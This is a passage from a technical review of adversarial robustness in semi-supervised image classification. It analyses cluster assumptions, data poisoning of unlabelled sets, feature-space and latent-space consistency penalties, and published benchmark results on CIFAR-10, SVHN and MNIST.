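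Carmon and colleagues set $\lVert\theta^*\rVert_2^2 = d$ and $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{n_0 d}$, where $n_0$ is the number of labels that gives a moderately accurate classifier. For $n_0 = 10$, $d = 100{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the formulas give roughly these errors:

| Training data | Clean error | Robust error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 labelled points | 16% | 92% |
| 300 labelled points | Below 0.001% | 0.8% |
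| 10 labelled and 650 unlabelled points | Below 0.001% | 0.8% |
| Best possible classifier | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The centres here are 20 standard deviations apart, so the cluster assumption holds almost perfectly. But a classifier trained on ten labelled points is mostly right on clean inputs and almost always wrong under attack. In general, no learning method can get robust error much below 50% from fewer than about $n_0\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}/(8\log d)$ labelled examples alone.

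Irrelevant data greatly increase the number of unlabelled points needed. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled points come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise around the origin. The signal in the average of the pseudo-labelled points is then multiplied by $\alpha$, while the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of points. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, the total number of unlabelled points has to grow by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, which means $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant ones. If half the points are irrelevant, the 650 in the table become about 2,600, of which 1,300 are relevant. If nine in ten are irrelevant, the total grows a hundredfold.

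Carmon and colleagues also prove that their self-training method cannot avoid this data requirement. With less than a constant fraction of that amount, the robust error stays at about 50% or more for some class centres. In their experiments on real images, irrelevant data hurt training with random noise more than training with PGD.

### When the data break the assumption

In all these results, the classes are nearly separate and most labels can spread correctly. Real data can depart from this in several ways, with different consequences for robustness.

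**Overlapping classes.** If the same image could belong to two classes, no classifier can always be right. A classifier that must also withstand perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ will make errors even if the classes only come within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Suppose one class is spread evenly between −1 and 0 on a line and the other between 0 and 1. A boundary at 0 classifies every unperturbed point correctly, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ an attacker can change the prediction for every point within 0.1 of the boundary, which is 10% of the data.

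Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to measure this effect on real datasets by blurring the distribution over the area an attacker can reach and estimating how much the classes then overlap. For CIFAR-10, they concluded that no method could guarantee a robust accuracy above 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method in 2023. This limit looks too low. Their figure for the best method in 2017, 53.89%, matches a result that Carmon and colleagues list at a budget of 2/255, so the limit probably refers to that budget. Bartoldson and colleagues' model kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at four times that budget. Unless AutoAttack misses many adversarial examples, the classes overlap less than Zhang and Sun estimate. Overlap may be a more serious problem for tasks that label individual pixels.

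The cluster assumption allows a class to contain several clusters, but expansion can then fail. Suppose that 5% of the images in the class "bird" show ostriches, and that these form an isolated cluster. If all of them are pseudo-labelled "deer", they have no correctly labelled neighbours to help correct the mistake. Consistency training will then make the wrong prediction stable across the cluster. The model will resist attacks that try to change this prediction, but its robust accuracy on ostriches will be zero.

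The ostrich example shows that it matters where pseudo-labels are wrong, as well as how many are wrong. Scattered errors do little harm in either theory, because they average out in the Gaussian model and correctly labelled neighbours outweigh them under expansion. However, the guarantee from Wei and colleagues weakens as $c$ falls. As $c$ approaches 3, the bound rises to the pseudo-labels' own error rate plus $3\mu$, so it no longer guarantees any improvement.

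Irrelevant images, which belong to none of the classes, still get pseudo-labels. In the Gaussian model they only add noise, which more data can overcome. Real irrelevant images could do more damage by filling the gap between two classes. Training is then less likely to put the boundary there, because the gap is no longer as sparse, and a label can spread from one class to the other through a chain of similar images.

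### Poisoned unlabelled data

An attacker can deliberately connect two classes with unlabelled data. Carlini inserted unlabelled images that formed a gradual path between a labelled image of one class and a chosen test image of another. Consistency training spread the label along the path, and the trained model misclassified the test image without any perturbation at test time. The inserted images made the cluster assumption false at that point by joining two groups that should have been separate.

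The attack often succeeded with very few inserted images. Carlini tested it on FixMatch and two similar methods, MixMatch and UDA, using three datasets and eight attempts for each combination. It succeeded in 67% of attempts when the inserted images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and in 91% when they made up 0.5%. Overall test accuracy didn't change, so ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the attack.

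The more accurate methods were also more vulnerable to the attack. It rarely worked on older methods such as VAT and Mean Teacher, which reached only about 60% accuracy in this setting, and it worked less often on the newer methods when Carlini deliberately trained them to a lower accuracy. This is probably because more accurate methods make more use of the structure of the unlabelled data, including structure that an attacker has added. On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the data poisoned, raising the number of labels from 40 to 4,000 cut the successful attacks on MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but seven in eight attacks on FixMatch still succeeded.

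## What does consistency on learned features constrain?

Consistency on learned features makes a classifier less sensitive to changes in those features. An attacker changes pixels, so this protects the prediction only if small changes to an image also cause small changes to its features. Most feature-based penalties do not ensure this. At least four different methods have names such as "feature-space" or "latent-space" consistency, which is partly why the topic is confusing.

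### Four methods with similar names

Write the classifier as $h(e(x))$, where $e$ is the encoder, $h$ is the head and $z = e(x)$ are the features.

*Feature perturbation* adds a perturbation $r$ to the features and penalises the difference between $h(z)$ and $h(z + r)$. For example, the text version of VAT in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) perturbs word embeddings, the lists of learned numbers that represent words. This method cut the test error from 7.39% to 5.91%, compared with 6.78% for random perturbations. Cross-consistency training, a method for labelling pixels, also perturbs features. The penalty makes the head more stable and, unless training blocks the gradient at $z$, also moves the features to places where the head is already stable. However, it never compares the features of two similar inputs. An attacker who edits a text swaps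 whole words, and the penalty does not limit how far a swap moves the embedding.

*Feature agreement* penalises the distance between the features of a clean image and those of an attacked copy. Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, use the penalty

$$\lVert e(x) - e(x_{\text{adv}}) \rVert_p.$$

The penalty is a response to earlier evidence that a network's features for a clean image and its nearly identical attacked version grow further apart in the deeper layers. The head doesn't appear in the formula, so the penalty trains only the encoder, although the head still affects which images the attack produces.

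*Class clustering* pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes different classes apart. Bui and colleagues do this with a second penalty, $w_{ij}\lVert e(x_i) - e(x_j)\rVert_p$, where $w_{ij}$ is 1 for two images of the same class and about −0.01 otherwise. This penalty needs labels and involves no perturbation.

*Latent-code perturbation* uses a separate generative model that encodes an image as a list of numbers, called a latent code, and decodes the code back into an image. The method perturbs the code, decodes it, and penalises the difference between the classifier's predictions for the original and decoded images. It does not perturb or compare the classifier's own features, so it is a form of input-space consistency with an unusual way of choosing the perturbed images.

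| Method | What changes | What the penalty compares | What the penalty trains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature perturbation | Hidden features | Outputs of the head | Head, and usually the encoder |
| Feature agreement | Image, under attack | Features of clean and attacked images | Encoder |
| Latent-code perturbation | Code in a separate generative model | Predictions for two images | Whole classifier |
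| Class clustering | Nothing | Features of different images | Encoder |

### From features to pixels

Suppose that the head makes the same prediction everywhere within a distance $\rho$ of the features $e(x)$, and that near $x$ the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. If an attacker moves the image by less than $\rho/L$, then

$$\lVert e(x') - e(x) \rVert_2 \;\le\; L\,\lVert x' - x \rVert \;<\; L \cdot \frac{\rho}{L} = \rho,$$

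so the prediction can't change. The bound $L$ has to hold throughout the region the attacker can reach, and not only at $x$ itself.

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, prove this for a network that adds random noise to its hidden features and takes a vote. The vote by itself guarantees only that the head is stable, which they call "frustratingly useless" because attackers perturb images rather than features. They therefore build the encoder from layers that preserve distances, so that $L = 1$ and the guarantee carries over to the image undiminished.

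Ordinary encoders have no such limit. With $\rho = 1$ and $L = 100$, measuring changes to the image in the L∞ norm, the guaranteed radius is 0.01, about a third of the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). Covering that budget with $\rho = 1$ would take an $L$ of about 32 or less. If the factor of 100 applied to L2 distances instead, the guaranteed L∞ radius could be 55 times smaller, which is less than a twentieth of one brightness level. This is because a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can be 55 times longer in L2 than in L∞.

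A factor of 100 is easy to reach. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known $L$, explain that a chain of layers stretches distances by at most the product of the layers' individual factors. Ten layers with a factor of 1.6 each could together stretch distances by a factor of about 110. The product is usually a large overestimate, but the true factor is unknown after ordinary training.

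The same problem affects the margin between a network's two highest raw scores. If $L$ covers the whole network, from image to scores, Brau and colleagues' guarantee in the L2 norm is

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that no stronger guarantee follows from the margin and $L$ alone. A large margin is therefore weak evidence of robustness when $L$ is unknown.

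Separating the images doesn't require a large $L$. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart. For two classes, an encoder could therefore map the training images of one class to −1 and those of the other to +1 with $L = 2/0.212$, or about 9.4. With the head's boundary at zero, $\rho$ would be 1 and the guaranteed radius 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. But feature perturbation doesn't favour learning such an encoder.

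The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an attack may move the features a long way in a direction that the head ignores. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, study linear heads, for which $\rho$ has an exact formula. If $s_j$ is the score for class $j$, $w_j$ is the head's weight vector for that class and $y$ is the predicted class, then

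$$\rho = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{s_y - s_j}{\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert_2}.$$

They took encoders that others had adversarially trained on one dataset, trained linear heads on them for another, and attacked the images to move the features as far as possible. Whenever the features moved by less than $\rho$, the attack did not change the prediction, and sometimes the prediction also held when they moved further. With an encoder trained on ImageNet and a head trained for CIFAR-10, the shift was smaller than $\rho$ for almost no test images, and accuracy fell steeply under attack.

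A good head doesn't necessarily make a classifier robust if its encoder is fragile. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves, for a simplified two-layer network, that even when an encoder is optimal for clean data, the head that performs best on clean data for a new task can be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Adversarial training of the encoder can prevent this.

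### The scaling loophole

A network can increase $\rho$ without becoming any more robust. Multiply all the features by ten and divide the head's weights by ten:

$$e'(x) = 10\,e(x), \qquad h'(z) = h(z/10), \qquad h'(e'(x)) = h(e(x)).$$

Every image gets the same scores as before, but $\rho$ and $L$ are both ten times larger, so $\rho/L$ is unchanged. In the earlier example, $\rho$ rises from 1 to 10 and $L$ from 100 to 1,000, and the guaranteed radius is still 0.01.

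A feature perturbation of fixed length now covers only a tenth of the distance to the boundary, so the penalty falls. If the penalty is VAT's divergence and the perturbation is small, the penalty falls by a factor of about 100, because the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Feature agreement has the opposite loophole. Dividing the features by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten cuts the distance between clean and attacked features to a tenth.

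Either enlarging or shrinking all the features can lower Bui and colleagues' class-clustering penalty. With ten equally common classes, one random pair in ten shares a class, and the average penalty is about $0.1W - 0.0091B$, where $W$ and $B$ are the average distances within and between classes. When $B$ is more than 11 times $W$, the penalty is negative, and enlarging the features lowers it without limit. When $B$ is less than 11 times $W$, shrinking them lowers it.

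Weight decay penalises large weights, which discourages extreme rescaling, and normalising the features to a fixed length prevents it. The text version of VAT normalises its word embeddings. But normalisation doesn't limit $L$. Features of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, yet the encoder can still send an image and its attacked copy to opposite sides of the sphere.

The loophole also makes distances in different feature spaces hard to compare. In Nern and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, attacks moved the features by 15.7 on average with the ImageNet encoder and by 0.98 with an encoder trained on CIFAR-100. Part of that difference could come from feature scale, so each shift is informative only relative to $\rho$.

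### Virtual adversarial training in a latent space

VAT's search relies on an approximation that holds only close to the image. Osada, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training*, tried to escape this limit by searching in the latent space of a generative model, the space of its codes. They compared two models:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each 32×32 image into 128 numbers and decodes them into an approximate copy, which is often blurry.
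- Glow is a chain of invertible steps. Its code has as many numbers as the image, and decoding restores the image exactly.

Training pushes the codes of both models towards a standard normal distribution. Osada and colleagues trained the generative model first, on the same images as the classifier, and used it only during the classifier's training. Each step works as follows:

1. Encode the image as $z = \text{Enc}(x)$.
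2. Draw a random unit vector $d$ and decode $z + \xi d$, where $\xi$ is tiny. Compute $g$, the gradient with respect to $d$ of the KL divergence between the predictions for $x$ and for the decoded image.
3. Set $r = \varepsilon\, g/\lVert g \rVert_2$. The best $\varepsilon$ was 1 in most cases and 1.5 for the VAE on SVHN.
4. Decode $z + r$ and penalise the divergence between the predictions for $x$ and for this new image.

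With Glow, this is VAT's power iteration in different coordinates. With the VAE, the decoded image differs from $x$ even when $r = 0$, so the divergence is already positive there and its gradient is generally not zero. The tiny random step therefore hardly matters, and the search amounts to one ordinary gradient step. The penalty also includes any effect the VAE's blur has on the prediction.

The table gives error rates on clean test images for classifiers trained with 1,000 labels on SVHN and 4,000 on CIFAR-10. "Augmented" means training also used small random shifts and, on CIFAR-10, flips.

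| Dataset | VAT | VAT plus entropy minimisation | Latent VAT with VAE | Latent VAT with Glow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 5.77% | 4.28% | 4.44% | 4.20% |
| SVHN, augmented | 5.42% | 3.86% | 4.20% | 3.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.92% | 13.15% | 13.90% | 9.94% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 11.36% | 10.55% | 14.64% | 7.34% |

Glow gave a large improvement on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it barely beat VAT with entropy minimisation. The 16.92% figure for VAT comes from Osada and colleagues' own run without image whitening; the published figure with whitening was 14.87%. The VAE did worse than ordinary VAT on augmented CIFAR-10, which Osada and colleagues attribute to its blurry reconstructions. With all the training labels and augmentation, Glow reduced the CIFAR-10 error from VAT's 5.81% to 3.94%.

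Osada and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy and did not test any of these classifiers against adversarial attacks, so their results don't show whether the method improves robustness.

They believed they were the first to use a latent space for consistency regularisation, but an earlier method came close. *Tangent-Normal Adversarial Regularization for Semi-supervised Learning* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model to split VAT's perturbation in two. One part moves the image along the surface on which the data lie, and the other is meant to move it directly away from that surface. Each has its own penalty. To save computation, the method makes the second part perpendicular only to the first, not to the whole surface.

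### Why stability on the manifold doesn't stop pixel attacks

Yu and colleagues' distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations is important for robustness. If the manifold assumption holds, photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface. An on-manifold perturbation then turns one plausible photograph into another, for example by changing the shape of a wing, while an off-manifold perturbation moves the image off the surface and often looks like faint noise. A VAE with a 128-number code can vary a CIFAR-10 image in at most 128 independent directions, but an attacker can use all 3,072.

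*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives an argument for why attacks leave the manifold. If a classifier is accurate and stable along the manifold near an image, its loss is almost constant there, so the gradient of the loss has almost no component along the manifold. A gradient attack then moves the image almost straight off the manifold. Training for on-manifold consistency can therefore succeed completely without shrinking the off-manifold part of the gradient.

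Stutz and colleagues tested this on images of letters that they generated from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. The point on the manifold closest to an attacked image was almost always the original image. Training on more data reduced both the test error and the success of on-manifold attacks, but hardly changed the success of ordinary attacks unless the model was adversarially trained. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new clean images. This fits Osada and colleagues' results, in which latent-space training improved clean accuracy.

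Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, compared on-manifold and off-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs of planes and cars. They approximated the image manifold with a 128-number code, the same size as in Osada and colleagues' VAE. The average L2 perturbation needed to change the prediction was about 0.30 for an unrestricted attack, 0.305 for an attack confined to off-manifold directions, and 1.87 for one confined to the manifold. The on-manifold part of an unrestricted attack contributed only 4% of the attack's effect on the class scores.

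Shamir and colleagues argue that training bends the decision boundary so that it runs close along the manifold, but their CIFAR-10 figures can be explained more simply, for the most part, by the much larger number of off-manifold directions. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the 128 on-manifold dimensions out of 3,072 would account for about 4% of an attack's effect, exactly as measured. An on-manifold attack would also have to be 4.9 times as large as an unrestricted one, and the measured ratio was 6.2. The network may therefore not favour off-manifold directions much. Under either explanation, a penalty restricted to the manifold leaves most of the attack's effect in place.

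Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a related result for two-layer networks trained on well-separated clusters. As the number of off-manifold dimensions grows, the L∞ perturbation needed to cause a misclassification shrinks towards zero, while the network still classifies clean points correctly. In their model, each cluster has a small random offset in the off-manifold directions. The network learns weights that respond to these offsets, so longer training doesn't remove the weakness. Their estimates of the true dimension of CIFAR-10 range from 9 to 32.

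Glow is a less clear case than the VAE, because its code can describe any image, on or off the manifold. But to give every coordinate of the code the same spread, Glow has to stretch directions in which photographs hardly vary. If Glow were linear and pixel values varied by only 0.001 in some direction, a step of length 1 in the code would move the image by at most 0.001 in that direction. The search would then mostly cover the directions in which photographs vary most. Real Glow models are not linear, so this argument only gives a reason to doubt that the search covers the other directions well.

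Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They used a generative model to recreate photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes, so every training and test image lay exactly on a known manifold. They then trained classifiers against attacks on the pixels, the latent code, or both. The pixel attack had an L∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual size for CIFAR-10.

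| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step pixel PGD | Under 50-step latent PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Against latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Against both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training against latent attacks gave the best clean accuracy in the table but practically no protection against pixel attacks. This training was tougher than Osada and colleagues' method, with true labels and a five-step search. The model kept 21.68% accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method, so testing it only with that weak attack would have made it look partly robust.

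The table also shows that pixel training gives little protection against latent attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) likewise says that adversarial training neglects on-manifold examples. Latent-space training may therefore help against attackers who make larger, realistic changes to an image, but these attacks are a different threat from perturbations within a small pixel budget.

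### What experiments should find

If this analysis is right, feature perturbation and class clustering should give almost no robust accuracy at 8/255 when the encoder trains only on clean or randomly distorted images. The head may become very stable and the classes may move far apart in feature space, but neither limits $L$. Latent-code perturbation with a VAE should improve clean accuracy but still fail under pixel attacks. With Glow, it might resist very small perturbations.

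Feature agreement is the most promising of the four methods because it directly reduces how far an attack can move the features. It should work only when training uses a strong attack to generate images, and replacing that attack with random noise should remove most of the benefit. The gain should be small relative to adversarial training with the same attack, which is the fair baseline, because the classification loss on attacked images already discourages harmful shifts in the features.

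Some of these methods will probably look more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack. If the features grow and the head's weights don't shrink to compensate, the class scores grow too, which can mask the gradients. A useful check is to attack the features directly and divide the largest shift by $\rho$. This ratio doesn't change when the features are rescaled. If accuracy under PGD rises but the ratio doesn't fall, masking is a likely explanation.

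## Does consistency on learned features improve robustness under attack?

Consistency on learned features improves robustness only if training also searches for attacks. Training on clean images can give a classifier neatly clustered features and still leave it with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a feature penalty to adversarial training usually raises accuracy under AutoAttack by one to three points, or by up to about five when labels are scarce. The best evidence that feature consistency itself matters comes from encoders that learn from attacked images without labels. Classifiers built on them are about as robust as adversarially trained ones.

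### Feature penalties on top of adversarial training

Bui and colleagues combined feature agreement and class clustering in a method called the Adversary Divergence Reduction Network (ADR). Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} + \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}.$$

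The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on clean and attacked images, so every version of ADR includes adversarial training. The other four terms are penalties, and each weight $\lambda$ is either 0 or 1.

| Penalty | Quantity | Acts on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local compactness | $\lVert e(x) - e(x_{\text{adv}}) \rVert_p$ | Features |
| Global compactness | $w_{ij} \lVert e(x_i) - e(x_j) \rVert_p$ | Features |
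| Confidence | Entropy of the predictions for $x$ and $x_{\text{adv}}$ | Predictions |
| Smoothness | $D\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \parallel p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{adv}})\big)$ | Predictions |

Bui and colleagues use the confidence and smoothness penalties to enforce the cluster assumption in feature space. They attribute the smoothness penalty to VAT, but it is closer to the penalty in TRADES because it uses attacks from adversarial training.

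On MNIST, they added the penalties one after another and attacked each model with 40-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.325.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 99.27% | 88.1% |
| + local compactness | 99.41% | 91.43% |
| + global compactness | 99.35% | 94.52% |
| + confidence and smoothness | 99.36% | 94.96% |

The two feature penalties each add about three points, while the cluster-assumption penalties add less than half a point. The order in which the penalties were added may explain some of this difference, since the cluster-assumption penalties came last, when there was the least room for improvement, and no model used them alone. The supplement also lists a confidence weight of zero for MNIST, so the last step may have added only the smoothness penalty.

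The attack in this ablation uses perturbations slightly larger than the training budget of 0.3. In a separate test at exactly 0.3, the full method beat adversarial training by only 2.4 points (96.55% against 94.15%), compared with 6.9 in the table. Much of the gain on MNIST therefore comes from accuracy falling more slowly once perturbations exceed the training budget.

CIFAR-10 is a harder test. The next table gives results for a perturbation budget of 0.031 and includes a multi-targeted attack, which runs PGD towards each wrong class and succeeds if any run does.

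| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Multi-targeted PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small CNN | Adversarial training | 67.86% | 33.12% | 18.73% |
| Small CNN | ADR | 69.09% | 37.67% | 22.58% |
| ResNet | Adversarial training | 78.84% | 44.08% | 41.20% |
| ResNet | ADR | 78.43% | 44.72% | 41.43% |
| ResNet | TRADES | 83.27% | 37.52% | 35.05% |
| ResNet | ADR with TRADES attacks | 82.02% | 40.17% | 37.70% |

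On the ResNet, the more accurate of the two networks, ADR outperforms adversarial training by 0.64 points under PGD-20 and 0.23 under the multi-targeted attack. Differences this small could easily come from random variation between training runs. ADR outperforms TRADES by more, 2.65 points, but the TRADES baseline is weak. The published TRADES model, a different network, had 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, and Bui and colleagues attribute their lower TRADES figure to architecture and tuning.

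Bui and colleagues also ran 100-step PGD and two similar attacks, and ADR kept its lead on the small network. But all of these attacks follow the same kind of gradient, so the results don't rule out gradient masking. Applying the penalties at an earlier or later layer of the small network changed its accuracy under PGD by less than one point.

In two-dimensional plots of the features, the adversarial images that still fooled the model lay apart from the clean images, and the model's predictions for them were uncertain. Bui and colleagues suggest using these differences to detect attacks, but an attacker who knew about the detector could search for perturbations that also make the model confident.

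### Features or predictions?

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, tested feature penalties with AutoAttack. Their method, ASCL, replaces the two compactness penalties with one contrastive loss. For an image with features $z_i$, this loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{e^{s(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{s(z_i, z_k)/\tau}},$$

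where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau = 0.07$. The set $P_i$ contains the attacked copy of the image and all other images of its class in the batch, both clean and attacked. The loss is low when the features of these images are much more similar to $z_i$ than the features of other classes are. It therefore rewards feature agreement and class clustering together. If $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, rescaling the features has no effect on the loss, which closes the scaling loophole.

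ASCL also penalises inconsistent predictions, using the same penalty as ADR's smoothness term. An ablation on CIFAR-10 varied the weights of the feature and prediction penalties while keeping the network, data and attack fixed, so it directly compares the two kinds of consistency. The first row is adversarial training, and "selective" means a version of the contrastive loss that keeps only the most relevant images in each batch.

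| Feature weight | Prediction weight | Clean | PGD, 250 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 48.1% | 36.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 80.1% | 46.5% | 34.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 79.2% | 45.6% | 34.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 77.4% | 50.6% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 2 | 75.4% | 53.0% | 40.0% |
| 0 | 3 | 73.3% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| 0 | 4 | 71.2% | 55.0% | 43.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 76.4% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| 1 (selective) | 2 | 75.5% | 53.7% | 42.0% |

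In this experiment, the prediction penalty accounts for nearly all of the robustness gained over adversarial training. The feature penalty alone slightly raises clean accuracy and slightly lowers robust accuracy. The AutoAttack figures come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the drop from 36.1% to 34.7% may be noise. The seven-point gain from the prediction penalty at weight 4 is much too large to be noise.

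The feature penalty is more useful when combined with the prediction penalty. The selective version of ASCL has about the same accuracy under AutoAttack as a prediction penalty of weight 3 (42.0% versus 42.3%), and its clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher.

ADR reached 38.6% under AutoAttack on the same network, 2.5 points more than adversarial training. The prediction penalty at weight 1 reached 38.2% without any feature term. Since ADR also includes that penalty, its two compactness terms may have contributed very little.

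On two larger networks, the feature penalty did better than the prediction penalty. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 48.81% | 51.12% |
| + prediction penalty | 49.39% | 51.87% |
| + feature penalty | 50.31% | 52.80% |
| + both | 49.66% | 52.53% |

These experiments used a different optimiser, and the classification loss apparently covered only attacked images. If so, the contrastive loss was the only part of training that used the labels of clean images, which may explain some of its advantage. The contrastive loss raised clean accuracy by 2.3 points on ResNet-18 and 2.8 on WideResNet. Whether to enforce consistency on features or on predictions therefore seems to depend on what the rest of the loss already does.

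On the WideResNet, adding the feature penalty lowered accuracy under 250-step PGD from 55.04% to 54.05% but raised it under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the penalty helps. On the small network, PGD overstated the robustness of plain adversarial training by 12 points.

### Feature penalties when labels are scarce

The gains from feature penalties are larger in semi-supervised learning. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, start from the idea that an ordinary attack may leave some fragile features unchanged. For instance, it may alter the colour of a digit but not its size, so the model can go on relying on size. Their method, WSCAT, searches for the perturbation that maximises

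$$D\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big) + \beta\, \ell_{\text{con}}(x'),$$

where $\ell_{\text{con}}$ is a contrastive loss on the features of the attacked image $x'$. It treats two images as similar if the current model predicts the same class for both, so it needs no labels. The attack tries to change the prediction and also to move the features away from those of the predicted class. Training then reduces the same quantity, together with the classification loss on labels and pseudo-labels.

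With $\beta = 0$, WSCAT differs from robust self-training only in the source of the pseudo-labels, which lets us estimate the effect of the feature term. The next table lists accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on CIFAR-100.

| Training | Source of pseudo-labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | None | 25.44% | 11.31% |
| WSCAT, labelled images only | None | 30.00% | 13.08% |
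| Robust self-training | Ordinary supervised model | 42.94% | 16.56% |
| WSCAT | Ordinary supervised model | 48.00% | 18.70% |
| WSCAT | Mean Teacher | 52.23% | 21.87% |

On CIFAR-10, the feature term adds 4.6 points without pseudo-labels and 5.1 with them. Better pseudo-labels add another 4.2, so the feature term accounts for only part of the full method's 9.3-point lead over robust self-training. In Ye and colleagues' separate experiments, robust self-training reached 50.68% with FixMatch's pseudo-labels and no feature term.

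The type of contrastive loss matters less. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that matches each attacked image's features only to those of its clean copy and treats all other images as dissimilar. It scored 51.20% on CIFAR-10, and a version that groups images by their fixed pseudo-labels scored 50.77%. Both are within 1.5 points of the full method, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on how the loss groups images into classes.

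It's unclear whether the benefit comes from the stronger attack or from the penalty, because the feature term is part of both and these ablations don't separate them. The attack does move features further than the one in TRADES. The advantage also seems to shrink when labels are plentiful. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, WSCAT trained on labelled images alone beat TRADES by 6.0 points with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, but by only 0.5 points when the same type of network had all the labels.

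The Mean Teacher model that produced the pseudo-labels had 43.56% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, but only 1.00% under PGD-20 and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

### Clusters learned from clean images

Well-clustered features don't resist attack if training uses only clean or randomly distorted images. For the ASCL paper, Bui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the original supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of randomly distorted images of the same class and involves no attacks. The network had 93.80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Five-step PGD reduced this to 1.2%, and both 250-step PGD and AutoAttack reduced it to zero.

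Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, reported much better results for ClusTR, which first trains a network in the ordinary way, then removes the last layer and fine-tunes the encoder with a clustering loss on clean images. It classifies an image by comparing the image's features with the centres of each class's clusters.

Alfarra and colleagues justify this with a guarantee of the $\rho/L$ kind. For two classes with one cluster each, centred at $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and an image $x$ whose features are closer to $\mu_1$, no L2 perturbation smaller than

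$$\frac{\lVert e(x) - \mu_2 \rVert^2 - \lVert e(x) - \mu_1 \rVert^2}{2L\,\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert}$$

can change the prediction. Here $\rho$ is the distance from the features to the plane halfway between the centres, and $L$ is the encoder's stretch factor. The clustering loss aims to increase the numerator but does nothing to limit $L$. Alfarra and colleagues estimated $L$ closely only for a small network on synthetic data, so their image classifiers come with no numerical guarantee.

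"ClusTR: Clustering Training for Robustness" tests those classifiers with 100-step PGD, using ten random restarts and a perturbation limit of 8/255. It also combines ClusTR with a fast version of TRADES that takes a single attack step.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-100 | SVHN, clean | SVHN, PGD-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 98.38% | 0.00% |
| ClusTR | 87.34% | 47.76% | 94.28% | 50.77% |
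| One-step TRADES | 81.07% | 43.42% | 86.36% | 42.24% |
| ClusTR + one-step TRADES | 91.03% | 74.04% | 95.06% | 84.75% |
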